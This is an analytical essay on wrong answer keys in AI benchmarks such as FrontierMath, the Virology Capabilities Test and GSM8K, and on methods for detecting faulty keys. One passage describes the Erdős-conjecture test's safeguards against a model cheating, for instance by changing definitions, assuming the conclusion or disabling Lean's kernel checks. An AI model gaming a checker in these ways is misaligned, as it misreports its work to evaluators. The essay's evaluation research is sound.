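Sampling chance can't explain why the second reviews of 2024 found so few faults. If 42% of the problems were faulty and the reviewers recognised every fault, even a sample of 20 would contain at most one faulty problem only about once in 3,500 draws. More likely, the reviewers missed most of the faults. If they flagged no sound problems, a 5% disagreement rate in a set where 42% are faulty means that they caught about one fault in eight.

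That estimate is rough because the set grew after November 2024, and the later problems may have been worse. The second reviewers may also have let some defects pass that Epoch counted in 2026. However, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical", which suggests that they affected the answer. Epoch hasn't published how many were in the wording, the keyed answer or the script. A fault in the script isn't a key error, so the share of key errors may be somewhat below 42%.

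This result also makes low disagreement rates elsewhere less reassuring. Humanity's Last Exam reports that reviewers rejected 15.4% of keyed answers. If those reviewers missed faults anywhere near as often as Epoch's did, the true share of faulty answers would be far higher.

The $7,500 reward doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the errors, since Tier 4 had a slightly lower share of faulty problems (19 of 50, or 38%) than Tiers 1–3 (128 of 300, or 43%). But Epoch removed a much larger share of the faulty problems in Tier 4 (7 of 19) than in Tiers 1–3 (5 of 128). Epoch gives no reasons for the removals, but a problem from the edge of someone's own research is probably harder for anyone else to repair.

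### Problems that looked too hard

Guessing hardly ever works on FrontierMath, so a model can match a wrong answer in the key only by repeating the writer's mistake or working out what a faulty question was meant to ask. Because 42% of the problems were faulty, the highest score a model could get on the first version may have been as low as 58%.

Epoch didn't know this in October 2025, when it pooled 127 runs of various models. Together, the runs had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%. Epoch guessed that the total would stay below 70% no matter how many more times the models were run. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that the models of the time probably couldn't solve about 20% of the problems.

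Version 2 changes how to interpret those results. At the error rate found later, about 124 of the 290 problems were faulty, and models had never solved 125. Many of the problems that looked too hard for the models were probably unsolved because they were faulty, though the two groups can't have been identical, because models sometimes match the key on a misprinted question. Epoch had also given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none. Epoch took this as a sign that more attempts would help GPT-5 little, but faulty problems would produce the same result.

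All scores rose on the corrected problems, and the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 came first with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Its answers matched the key on 36 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems, so at most five of those keys are still wrong, unless the model made the same mistakes as the problem writers.

Those shared mistakes are the main remaining worry, as with HLE-Verified, because an AI-assisted review is unlikely to flag them. Reviewers may also defer too readily to a model's objections. After the Berkeley weekend, the mathematician Yang-Hui He said that o4-mini had mastered "proof by intimidation", because it stated everything with so much confidence. Mathematicians can at least check a disputed argument line by line until they find the false step.

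### A correct count of the wrong thing

People use the word "verified" for three different checks. A matching script confirms that a submitted answer equals the key. Recomputing the answer can confirm the key itself. A formal proof confirms that a precisely stated theorem is true. An answer can pass all three checks and still be wrong, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a question asks how many different bracelets one can make from six beads, each black or white. Two bracelets count as the same if one can be rotated or flipped to match the other. The question's writer has a program list all 64 colourings, group the ones that match after rotation, and count the groups. The program finds 14, and the writer enters that number in the key.

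The writer forgot that a bracelet can be flipped over. The patterns black-black-white-black-white-white and black-black-white-white-black-white can't be rotated to match, but they are mirror images, so flipping one produces the other. They are the only such pair, and the right answer is 13.

The matching script now accepts 14 and rejects 13. Running the program again gives 14, and so does a new program that follows the same rule. A computer-checked proof could correctly establish that there are exactly 14 patterns when only turning counts. Tests on smaller bracelets wouldn't help either, because the two ways of counting give the same results for one to five beads (2, 3, 4, 6 and 8) and first differ at six. To find the error, somebody has to compare the rule in the program with the rule in the question.

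Something similar happened with PLD1, one of FrontierMath's public problems. Its wording contained an error, and several models answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the question as written. The key had the answer to the question the writer had meant to ask. Epoch corrected the wording in January 2026 but left the old scores unchanged, since the public problems serve only as illustrations.

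A computation can also depend on an unproved assumption. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the writer of one problem that models had not solved suggests that they miss it because they assume something plausible without trying to prove it. The writer had to prove the point in the original research and found that the truth was more subtle. A less careful writer could have made the same assumption and produced a wrong key, and any program built on that assumption would have confirmed the wrong answer.

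The safest computational check therefore uses a different method from the writer's. Jay Pantone, who wrote two other Tier 4 problems, found that models had solved both correctly but with unintended numerical shortcuts. Such shortcuts spoil a test of mathematical reasoning, but they can help check an answer key because they don't repeat the steps of the official solution.

### Checking an answer without a key

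For some problems, a program can test an answer directly, without an answer key. Epoch uses such programs, which it calls verifiers, in a separate collection of unsolved problems. One of these problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Such a matrix is extremely hard to find, but an ordinary computer can check one almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026, a team of three people working with Anthropic's model Claude reported a solution.

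Verifiers can contain errors too. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch tests them on problem variants with known solutions and has people and AI models review the code. Even so, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) lists two problems that Epoch withdrew in July because their verifiers couldn't reliably recognise correct solutions. Some other verifiers provide strong numerical evidence but not proof. For example, a method that factors certain very large numbers within a time limit almost certainly solves the underlying problem, but a few successes don't prove that it always works.

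This approach suits questions that ask for an object with stated properties. It is less useful for a question that asks for the largest or the only such object, because a verifier that confirms one example can't rule out a larger one or a second one.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof can rule out better examples. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. By 2026, AI models could write such proofs for some open research problems.

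In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested this on 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models had up to $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two, for $218 and $247, and four other models settled none. By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI (2026).

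The researchers assumed that a model might cheat, so they kept a trusted copy of each conjecture and used a checker called Comparator, which accepts a proof only if it proves exactly that statement. A model therefore can't change a definition to make the conjecture trivial, add the conclusion as an assumption, or switch off the kernel's checks. Lean itself may have bugs, but Epoch expects false acceptances to be very rare.

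The same method could check answer keys. Someone would write the question in Lean with the keyed answer filled in, and a model would try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. If the Lean statement matches the question, a proof would confirm the keyed answer and a disproof would refute it. If the model managed neither, the item would remain uncertain. Adamczewski and Bloom did something close to this for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks for the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so they wrote a conjecture for each number.

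One $300 attempt at each of FrontierMath's 338 remaining problems would cost about $101,000, less than the $120,000 that GPQA cost to make. Checking a key is also easier for a model than tackling an unsolved conjecture, because the problem's writer has already supplied a solution. Lean's kernel checks a proof regardless of who wrote it, so this method would avoid the circularity that weakens HLE-Verified's repaired keys, at least for questions that someone can state in Lean.

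Many attempts would still fail, because a research problem often depends on published theorems that are not yet in Lean's library. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. An OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture in an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove one deep result from first principles. Keys that come from long calculations pose another difficulty. Lean can save time by handing a calculation to its compiler, but Comparator rejects proofs that do this because a dishonest prover can exploit the shortcut.

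### Whether the statement matches the question

Even when a proof is perfect, people must still confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the question in words. In the bracelet example, a reader would have to notice that the statement allows turning but not flipping. This check takes a minute and requires far less skill than solving the problem.

The job is harder at research level. Of the 68 Erdős conjectures, 50 already had Lean statements in a public library maintained by Google DeepMind, and Epoch had AI write the other 18. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, reviewed each of these to make sure it represented the original. Epoch still warned that its staff weren't Lean experts and that errors might remain, and it was looking for specialists to review the statements again. Few people know both the mathematics well enough to understand the question and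 Lean well enough to understand the code.

Sometimes a question has more than one meaning. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system worked on Erdős problem 741, part of which concerns the "density" of a set of whole numbers. Density is roughly the share of whole numbers up to some limit that belong to the set, as that limit grows. For some sets the share never settles on one value, so mathematicians also use an upper density, based on the highest level the share keeps returning to, and a lower density, based on the lowest. The system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version with lower density is still open. Both results are correct, but someone who saw only one could easily believe it settled the whole question.

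For unclear problems in the Erdős set, Bloom chose the version that best captured the spirit of the original, usually the hardest one. This is sensible for setting a challenge but would work poorly for checking an answer key. To find out whether the keyed answer is the only right one, a checker has to write down every reading that a competent solver might adopt. If two readings lead to different answers, the question has a key error, even if Lean accepts a proof of the keyed answer under one reading.

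## The Virology Capabilities Test, where most experts miss the keyed answer

The answer key for a question about a failed laboratory experiment usually depends on what specialists agree is right, and Lean can't check it. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a test with such questions, in April 2025. Virologists who answered questions from their own specialities gave the keyed answer only 22.1% of the time, far less often than GPQA's experts did. When specialists usually miss the keyed answer, one more miss is weak evidence that the key is wrong, so a checker needs stronger evidence.

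### How SecureBio built the test

Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* summarizes the task as deciding which factors in the scenario to change and which are irrelevant. The test covers methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, but leaves out a small amount of material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

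According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the organisation recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was almost six years), and 68 of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own experiments. Other experts reviewed and edited every question. SecureBio then discarded any that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports only 57 contributing experts, perhaps because some writers had no question in the final set.

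More than a third of the draft questions were dropped, but the announcement doesn't state how many failed because reviewers rejected the answer and how many because they were too easy to look up. It also doesn't state how many reviewers read each question or how they settled disputes. It describes each answer as the consensus of "a few virologists".

The web-search test slightly favours questions with wrong keys, as GPQA's condition on non-experts did. But SecureBio's list of steps doesn't include a model filter, which would favour them more strongly, so the VCT probably avoided that source of wrong keys.

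### How the experts were tested

SecureBio gave the experts questions that matched their stated specialities and that they had neither written nor reviewed. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026).

Experts taking the test could not consult colleagues. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's announcement recalls that doctoral students with a failed experiment would usually ask several colleagues for advice, so the test measured experts without one of their normal ways of solving such problems.

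The announcement doesn't give the number of experts tested, but the published comparisons suggest it was 36. SecureBio and AI Frontiers report that six AI models outperformed 53%, 67%, 75%, 81%, 89% and 94% of the experts. Among numbers below 50, only 36 can produce all six percentages after rounding (the counts would be 19, 24, 27, 29, 32 and 34). However, AI Frontiers puts the best model at 95% instead of 94%, which isn't possible with 36 experts, so 36 is only the likely number.

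Images don't seem to explain the low scores. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only questions in a later version of the test, about the same as the expert score on the full original test.

### All-or-nothing grading

The VCT's makers can present a question in three ways: with one correct option, with several correct statements to select, or as an open question that a grader marks against a rubric. They recommend the second format and used it for the experts. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer scores only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Reflection AI writes the rule as

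Accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ].

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of statements the key marks as correct for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the answerer selects. The term in brackets is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise.

An invented example from baking shows how strict this is. A loaf has failed to rise, and the baker has to select the true statements:

- Old yeast could be the cause.
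- Very hot water could have killed the yeast.
- More salt would have helped the yeast.
- A hotter oven would have helped.
- A longer rest in a warm place might have helped.

The key marks the first, second and last statements as correct. But a loaf rises a little in the first minutes of baking, and a hotter oven can increase that rise, so an experienced baker might also select the fourth. That baker would score zero despite agreeing with the key on four of the five statements.

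An expert who has an independent 80% chance of being right on each of five statements has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of getting all five right. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of statements, followed by the per-statement accuracy that would produce the experts' actual score.

| Statements in the question | Chance of getting all right at 80% per statement | Accuracy per statement that gives a score of 22.1% | Chance of getting all right by tossing a coin for each |
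|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 69% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 33% | 74% | 3.1% |
| 7 | 21% | 81% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 11% | 86% | 0.1% |

A score of 22.1% could come from experts who judged about three statements in four correctly, but it could also come from experts who knew much less. An expert who fully understands one question in five, and guesses at random on every statement in the rest, would score about 22.5% on five-statement questions while getting only 60% of the statements right. Accuracy on individual statements would distinguish these two kinds of expert, whose all-or-nothing scores are nearly the same.

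The format magnifies mistakes in the key too. If the key is right about 97% of individual statements and its mistakes are independent, it is completely right on only 86% of five-statement questions and 74% of ten-statement ones. Someone who judges every statement correctly is still marked wrong on the whole question if the key is wrong about even one. Ambiguity also does more harm than in an ordinary multiple-choice question, where a doubtful option doesn't matter if another is clearly better. In this format, every statement has to be clearly true or clearly false.

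### Why the experts scored so low

Wrong keys can't be the main reason most experts miss the keyed answer. To explain every miss, about 78% of the keys would have to be wrong, and AI models match the key far too often for that. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's model a score of about 61%, leaving out any questions it refused to answer. If the model never matched a wrong key, at most 39% of the keys could be wrong. Even if 39% were wrong and no expert matched any of those, the experts would have scored only about 36% on the questions with correct keys.

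The model could have matched some wrong keys by making the same mistakes as the question writers. But if 78% of the keys were wrong, it would have had to match wrong keys on at least 39% of the questions, and lucky guesses would add very little in this format. Ho and Berg (2025) made a similar argument in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, when the best score was 43.8%. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 had called the test saturated because the model beat the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since errors in half of the questions would be implausible after such an extensive review, and later scores support their view.

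The low scores may partly reflect the rarity of the practical knowledge that SecureBio set out to test. A virologist may have used a method for years without meeting the particular failure in the question. However, experts also do badly on SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory methods and uses the same format and grading. According to Reflection AI, a score of 33% on that test beats the median expert, again on questions matched to the experts' fields. Because the methods are routine, strict grading explains these low scores better than rare knowledge does, though the same organisation made both tests, and both could have ambiguous statements.

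Ho and Berg provide more direct evidence about the grading. They compared results from the VCT paper and found that AI models did worse when they had to select all the correct statements than in either of the other two formats. Expert scores in the other two formats would show how much of the experts' difficulty came from the grading.

The models have no laboratory experience, so they must have learned the answers from text. SecureBio thinks they have combined advice scattered across papers, patents and online forums. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with access to language models beat experts on three of the four biology tests for which they had expert scores. Only ten novices took written tests like these, and they had backgrounds such as English and philosophy. If they could find the answers with a model's help, much of the knowledge must exist in writing, even if no single virologist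 has read it all.

This is only partly reassuring about the key. A model that has learned the written consensus will match a key that follows the same consensus, whether or not the advice works in the laboratory. Many of the questions come from the writers' own experiments, but SecureBio doesn't report repeating any of them to check an answer. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam also appealed to contributors' laboratory experience, which an outsider can't easily test in either case.

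SecureBio's explanation is that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying the expert consensus. This is plausible because a group's majority vote can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose that experts are right on 74% of statements, as in the five-statement row of the table, and make independent mistakes. If three of them vote on each statement, the majority gets all five right about 40% of the time. With five voters, the figure is about 54%.

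But a key decided by a simple vote of three such experts would be wrong on 60% of the questions. The models' scores suggest that the real key is better than that, which is reasonable because the question's writer had usually dealt with the problem in person, and reviewers could rewrite or remove statements they disagreed about.

Testing experts in groups would help to separate these explanations. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* announced a $37,000 grant for such a test, but no result seems to have appeared. If groups scored around 50%, individual gaps in knowledge and the strict grading would explain most of the low individual score. If they stayed near 22%, the experts would have to share beliefs that the question writers don't hold, and the key would look much more doubtful.

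Even a fairly large number of wrong keys wouldn't overturn the finding that models beat the experts on this test. OpenAI's o3, the best model in April 2025, scored 44% on the whole test, and the experts scored 22%. If 20% of the keys were wrong and nobody's answers matched them, the scores on the questions with correct keys would be 55% for o3 and 28% for the experts. The finding would be in doubt only if models shared the question writers' mistakes much more often than other virologists did.

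### What reviewers should see first

SecureBio calls its peer review "double-blind", which in academic publishing means that writers and reviewers don't know each other's names. This stops reviewers from deferring to a famous virologist, but it doesn't stop them from reading the answer and rationale before thinking about the question. SecureBio doesn't say in its announcement whether they did.

The order matters because a reviewer who reads a fluent rationale first may never think of the alternative they would have found on their own. This risk is greater for the VCT than for most tests, because reviewers who would miss the keyed answer about four times in five without help have little basis for challenging a confidently written explanation.

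When reviewers answer a VCT question before seeing its key, a miss is only weak evidence that the key is wrong, because experts miss most of the right keys anyway. Suppose that 15% of the keys are wrong, and that an expert who hasn't seen them matches 25% of the right keys and 3% of the wrong ones. A match would then cut the chance that a key is wrong from 15% to about 2%, but a miss would raise it only to 19%. Rejecting every question that a reviewer missed would therefore throw away most of the good ones. If the VCT had required two reviewers to match each key without seeing it, and all its questions were equally hard, only about 16 of the 322 would have survived.

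Blind answers are far more useful if reviewers record a verdict on each statement. If three reviewers are each right on 74% of statements and make independent mistakes, the chance that all three disagree with the key is about 2% when the key is right about a statement and 41% when it is wrong. If 3% of the key's verdicts are wrong, three blind objections to the same statement raise the chance that the key is wrong about it to about 42%, which is easily enough to justify going back to the writer.

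Reviewers could then read the rationale and answer again. The share of misses they concede would help to show why they missed the key. An expert who admits to overlooking a detail supports the key, while one who still objects has found either an ambiguity or a possible error. In GPQA, experts explained their own mistake in a quarter of the cases where they had missed the key. If the VCT's experts did the same, agreement would rise from 22% to about 42%, and most of the keys would still lack the support of the expert who tried the question. SecureBio's announcement doesn't give the share of misses that experts conceded, or mention showing them the rationale.

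A high rate of concession could also mean that experts are easily persuaded. The makers could measure this by adding some questions with deliberately wrong answers and plausible rationales, much as Recchia and colleagues planted errors in worked solutions. Suppose that experts concede 95% of their misses on questions whose key everyone accepts, 40% on those with planted errors, and 80% on the rest of the test. Wrong keys would then account for about 27% of the misses on the rest of the test, even though the 80% alone would look like strong support for the key.

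There is little direct evidence of how much seeing the answer first, rather than last, changes reviewers' verdicts. Recchia and colleagues' checks of GPQA Diamond and MedQA differed in too many other ways to isolate this effect. A fair comparison would randomly assign reviewers of the same questions to see the answer first or last. The makers of any of these tests could run one cheaply during their normal review.

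### The 2026 revision

The test's makers themselves noticed possible errors in the answer key. In its announcement, SecureBio mentions "a few consistent cases" in which AI models disagreed with the key, but doesn't report whether the models or the key turned out to be right. SecureBio also asks how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. Cai likewise expects that tests beyond human expert performance will need new tools.

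The closest thing to a published re-check is SecureBio's own revision, VCT-v2, released on 24 July 2026. It has 279 questions, 43 fewer than the original. The number with images fell from 221 to 172, but the number without them rose from 101 to 107, so SecureBio must have added or converted some questions as well as removing others. SecureBio calls the new version "more shortcut-resistant", which presumably means that a model is less able to pick out the correct statements from clues in their wording.

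Such clues would weaken the argument that models' high scores support the key, because a model could match the key without knowing any virology. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. If shortcuts had produced much of its original score, it should have scored lower on the new version.

The equal scores also suggest that SecureBio did more than delete wrong keys. If it had only removed 43 questions with wrong keys, all of which the model had missed, the score would have risen from 61% to about 70%. The revision could have removed both wrong keys, which would raise the score, and shortcuts, which would lower it. A list of the changes, with a reason for each, would show whether this happened without revealing any hazardous content.

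Outsiders have to be careful when comparing published scores, because the scores can come from different versions of the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that the developers' own reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 used an early variant with slightly different questions. Reflection AI ran only the text-only part of VCT-v2, where the best of its 13 models scored 56.4%. The expert figure is also less certain than it looks, because experts often answer only a small part of a SecureBio test. In April 2026, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0% on the VCT, beating every expert who took it. On another SecureBio test, one expert had answered only two questions.

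## Finding wrong keys from the pattern of answers

On the Virology Capabilities Test, one expert disagreeing with the key is weak evidence that the key is wrong. The combined answers of many people or AI models are more informative, because they show who misses a question as well as how many do. A key looks suspicious if those who do best on the test overall tend to disagree with it and those who do worst tend to agree. A checker can notice this pattern without knowing any virology.

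### Strong models fail, weak models pass

Truong and colleagues used this idea to screen AI benchmarks. They start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, and enter a 1 wherever the model's answer matched the key. An invented example with five strong and five weak models shows what they look for.

| Question | Strong models that match the key | Weak models that match the key | Correlation between strength and matching |
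|---|---|---|---|
| Right key | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Wrong key | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −0.4 |

The answer key for one MMLU question defines a "parsimonious" statistical model as one that "includes too many variables", when the term means the opposite. An AI model that knows the term picks "as few variables as possible" and loses the mark, while one that guesses at random gets it a quarter of the time.

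For their main signal, Truong and colleagues compare each question with every other question instead of with overall strength. For each pair, they estimate how strongly success on one question goes with success on the other, using the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a continuous scale of skill lies behind each right or wrong answer. They then average each question's correlations and send the questions with the lowest averages to a human reviewer.

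The correlations should be positive if a benchmark's questions all measure one ability. Researchers usually report a single average score per model, which makes sense only if that number captures nearly everything about how the model performs. Truong and colleagues show that the questions must then follow the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

P(right) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − z)).

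Here θ is the answerer's ability and z is the question's difficulty. An answerer whose ability is one unit above the difficulty is right 73% of the time, and one whose ability is one unit below it is right 27% of the time. A higher θ improves the chances on every question, so answerers who get one question right should be more likely to get any other question right.

A negative correlation means that something in this account is false, but not necessarily the key. The question may measure a different skill, in which case a model could reason well and still get it wrong. For example, one item in a Thai school exam asks what a doctor should do on the way to an emergency when the national anthem starts and everyone is expected to stand still. The keyed answer is to run by a route where nobody can see. The Thai reviewer thought that taking the quickest route was morally better and that the key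 reflected the examiners' emphasis on outward conformity.

### What the reviewers confirmed

Truong and colleagues tried the screen on nine question sets and had reviewers read the fifty most suspicious questions in each.

| Question set | Models | Questions | Share of the set that reviewers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90 | 997 | 5% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 79 | 271 | 18% |
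| MMLU clinical knowledge | 79 | 252 | 20% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 79 | 261 | 19% |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 79 | 565 | 9% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 91 | 998 | 5% |
| OpenbookQA (everyday science) | 91 | 500 | 10% |
| ThaiExam (school and finance exams) | 40 | 560 | 9% |
| AIR-Bench (AI safety) | 41 | 5,693 | 1% |

On the set where the screen worked best, reviewers confirmed that 42 of the 50 questions (84%) were faulty. For comparison, an earlier team revising GSM8K had marked 88 of the 997 questions as invalid, so 50 questions picked at random would have included four or five of those.

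The 84% is the share of flagged questions that are faulty, so it doesn't measure how many faulty questions the screen missed. When Truong and colleagues tested three signals on GSM8K, each missed some of the known faults, and different signals found different ones.

"Faulty" also covers problems other than wrong keys, such as grading errors. For one GSM8K question whose answer is $7, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues also had o1, an OpenAI model, review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and people checked the results. About 30 questions were faulty, but about 28 of those had grading problems and only about one had a wrong key. They report 98% precision for o1, which is hard to reach with about 30 faulty questions, so the figure may be the share of all 100 that o1 classified correctly. Multiple-choice sets should have fewer grading problems, so the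 mix of faults in GSM8K may not be typical.

Some confirmed faults are clear. In one question, a car worth $20,000 loses 21% of its value each year. The key gives $7,400, which comes from subtracting $4,200 three times, but taking 21% off the remaining value each year gives about $9,861. Other faults depend on how strict the reviewer is. One question asks students to factor 36 − 9x², and the reviewer rejected the key, 9(2 − x)(2 + x), because two other options also multiply out correctly. Many mathematics teachers would reply that "factor" means "factor completely". A single psychologist who specialises in mathematics tests reviewed both mathematics sets. Including some unflagged questions would have shown how readily the reviewer found fault with any question.

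The same reviewer found 16 faults in GSM8K that the earlier revision had missed. Some of these may be grading problems, since the earlier team had looked only for wrong keys and ambiguous wording. Even so, a one-minute calculation can help find faults that remain after a systematic clean-up.

Small projects can use a simpler check. Before comparing 15 models on four statistics exams, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) reread every multiple-choice question where at most one model had matched the key. They found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. The other questions they reread were hard, relied on images or needed results from an earlier question. This check misses wrong keys that two or more models match. If each of 15 models had an independent 10% chance of matching a wrong key, that would happen 45% of the time.

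### Estimating accuracy without a key

Truong and colleagues' screen compares models' answers with an existing key. Older methods infer the correct answers and each answerer's skill together, using only the answers given. They suit panels of human reviewers, whose accuracy is also unknown.

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the best-known method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They developed it for medical records, where observers may describe the same patient differently and nobody knows the truth. The method can start by treating the majority's answer as provisionally right. It then estimates how often each observer makes each kind of mistake, judged against the provisional answers, and recalculates the probability that each answer is right, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates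 stabilize.

The method estimates each kind of mistake separately, so it can distinguish a reviewer who rejects too many correct keys from one who accepts wrong ones. The two reviewers could have the same overall accuracy, but a rejection from the first would be much weaker evidence that a key is wrong.

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, solved a similar problem in anthropology. A fieldworker who asks villagers which diseases are contagious has no answer key for the local beliefs and doesn't know which villagers are well informed. Their cultural consensus theory assumes that each question has one right answer for everybody, that people answer independently apart from their shared knowledge, and that any given person is equally likely to know the answer to each question.

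On true-or-false questions, let D be the share of answers a person knows, with guesses on the rest. If M is the share of questions on which two people give the same answer, then

D₁D₂ = 2M − 1.

Suppose reviewers Ann, Ben and Cal judge a long list of keys as right or wrong. Ann and Ben agree on 82% of them, and Cal agrees with each of them on 66%. The products of their values are then 0.64 for Ann and Ben, and 0.32 for Cal with either. The values that fit are 0.8 for Ann and Ben and 0.4 for Cal. Counting lucky guesses, Ann and Ben are each right 90% of the time and Cal 70%.

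Under these estimates, a majority's reliability depends on who is in it. If right and wrong keys are equally common, Ann and Ben are right 97% of the time when they outvote Cal. Ben and Cal are right only 70% of the time when they outvote Ann, because Ann's and Ben's opposing votes cancel out and only Cal's remains.

But −0.8, −0.8 and −0.4 produce the same products. Those values describe three reviewers who are wrong 90%, 90% and 70% of the time and who agree because they share false beliefs. We can't tell the two cases apart from the agreement rates. Romney and colleagues assume that no values are negative, and warn that the method is very sensitive to people who "know" wrong answers.

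In one test, 41 students answered 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. The method estimated each student's knowledge without using the key, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with estimates made from the key. It also inferred 39 of the 40 correct answers. It failed on whether Burton is the last name of the star of *Spartacus*. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most of the students answered "true".

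The theory gives a rough idea of how many reviewers a key needs. Settling 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence takes nine people with a D of 0.7 (right 85% of the time) or 23 with a D of 0.5 (right 75% of the time). The audits of hard benchmarks typically had two or three reviewers per question.

The theory can also indicate when questions have no agreed answer. When 24 people in a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, a single scale of knowledge explained most of their agreement. But no single scale fitted when people there sorted the same diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, and Romney and colleagues concluded that people had no shared set of beliefs to recover. A benchmark maker could use the same test to find subjects where experts belong to rival schools.

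### Two votes against one

A small panel makes the effect of shared mistakes easier to see. Three reviewers, each right 70% of the time, judge whether a key is right. Two accept it and one rejects it. If right and wrong keys are equally common and the reviewers err independently, the chance that the key is right is

(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.147/0.210 = 70%.

One acceptance and one rejection cancel out, so the panel provides no more evidence than a single reviewer. If all three had accepted the key, the chance that it is correct would be 93%.

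A rejected key is less likely to be wrong when most keys are right. If 15% of keys are wrong, a key that two of the three reviewers reject has only a 29% chance of being wrong. If all three reject it, the chance rises to 69%.

All these figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. The table shows what happens when they share a source, such as a textbook. It again assumes that half the keys are wrong, and each reviewer is still right 70% of the time.

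| How the reviewers reach their verdicts | Chance that a majority of two to one is right | Chance that a unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three independently | 70% | 93% |
| The two in the majority always copy the same source, the third is independent | 50% | 84% |
| All three copy one source half the time and are independent otherwise | 70% | 76% |

In the second row, the two matching votes count as only one, so the split is a tie. In the third row, reviewers split only when they have worked independently, so a split is as informative as before. Unanimity is much less informative, because often all three have just consulted the same book.

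### How much models share their mistakes

AI models are cheap reviewers, and a benchmark maker can easily ask ten of them about every key. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent evidence such panels provide. Their models judged which of two replies was better, and the researchers compared the verdicts with trusted labels. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

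n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two styles of prompt each. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The errors of three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56, so those models were worth only 1.4. Adding similar judges soon stops helping, because a panel with correlation ρ can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent judges, so even a thousand judges with a correlation of 0.56 would be worth fewer than two.

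*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern in a panel of nine models, which was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer tend to give the same wrong answers, and that more accurate models share wrong answers more often than weaker ones.

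The effect can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. If that test's key has no errors, a checker who flagged every answer in the key that differed from the majority's would raise false alarms on about 16% of the questions.

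Models may choose the same wrong answers because some names are more familiar than others. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gives an example in which a model chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a model run several times tends to repeat its own errors, so the eight attempts per model in HLE-Verified's cross-checks provide much less evidence than eight separate reviewers would.

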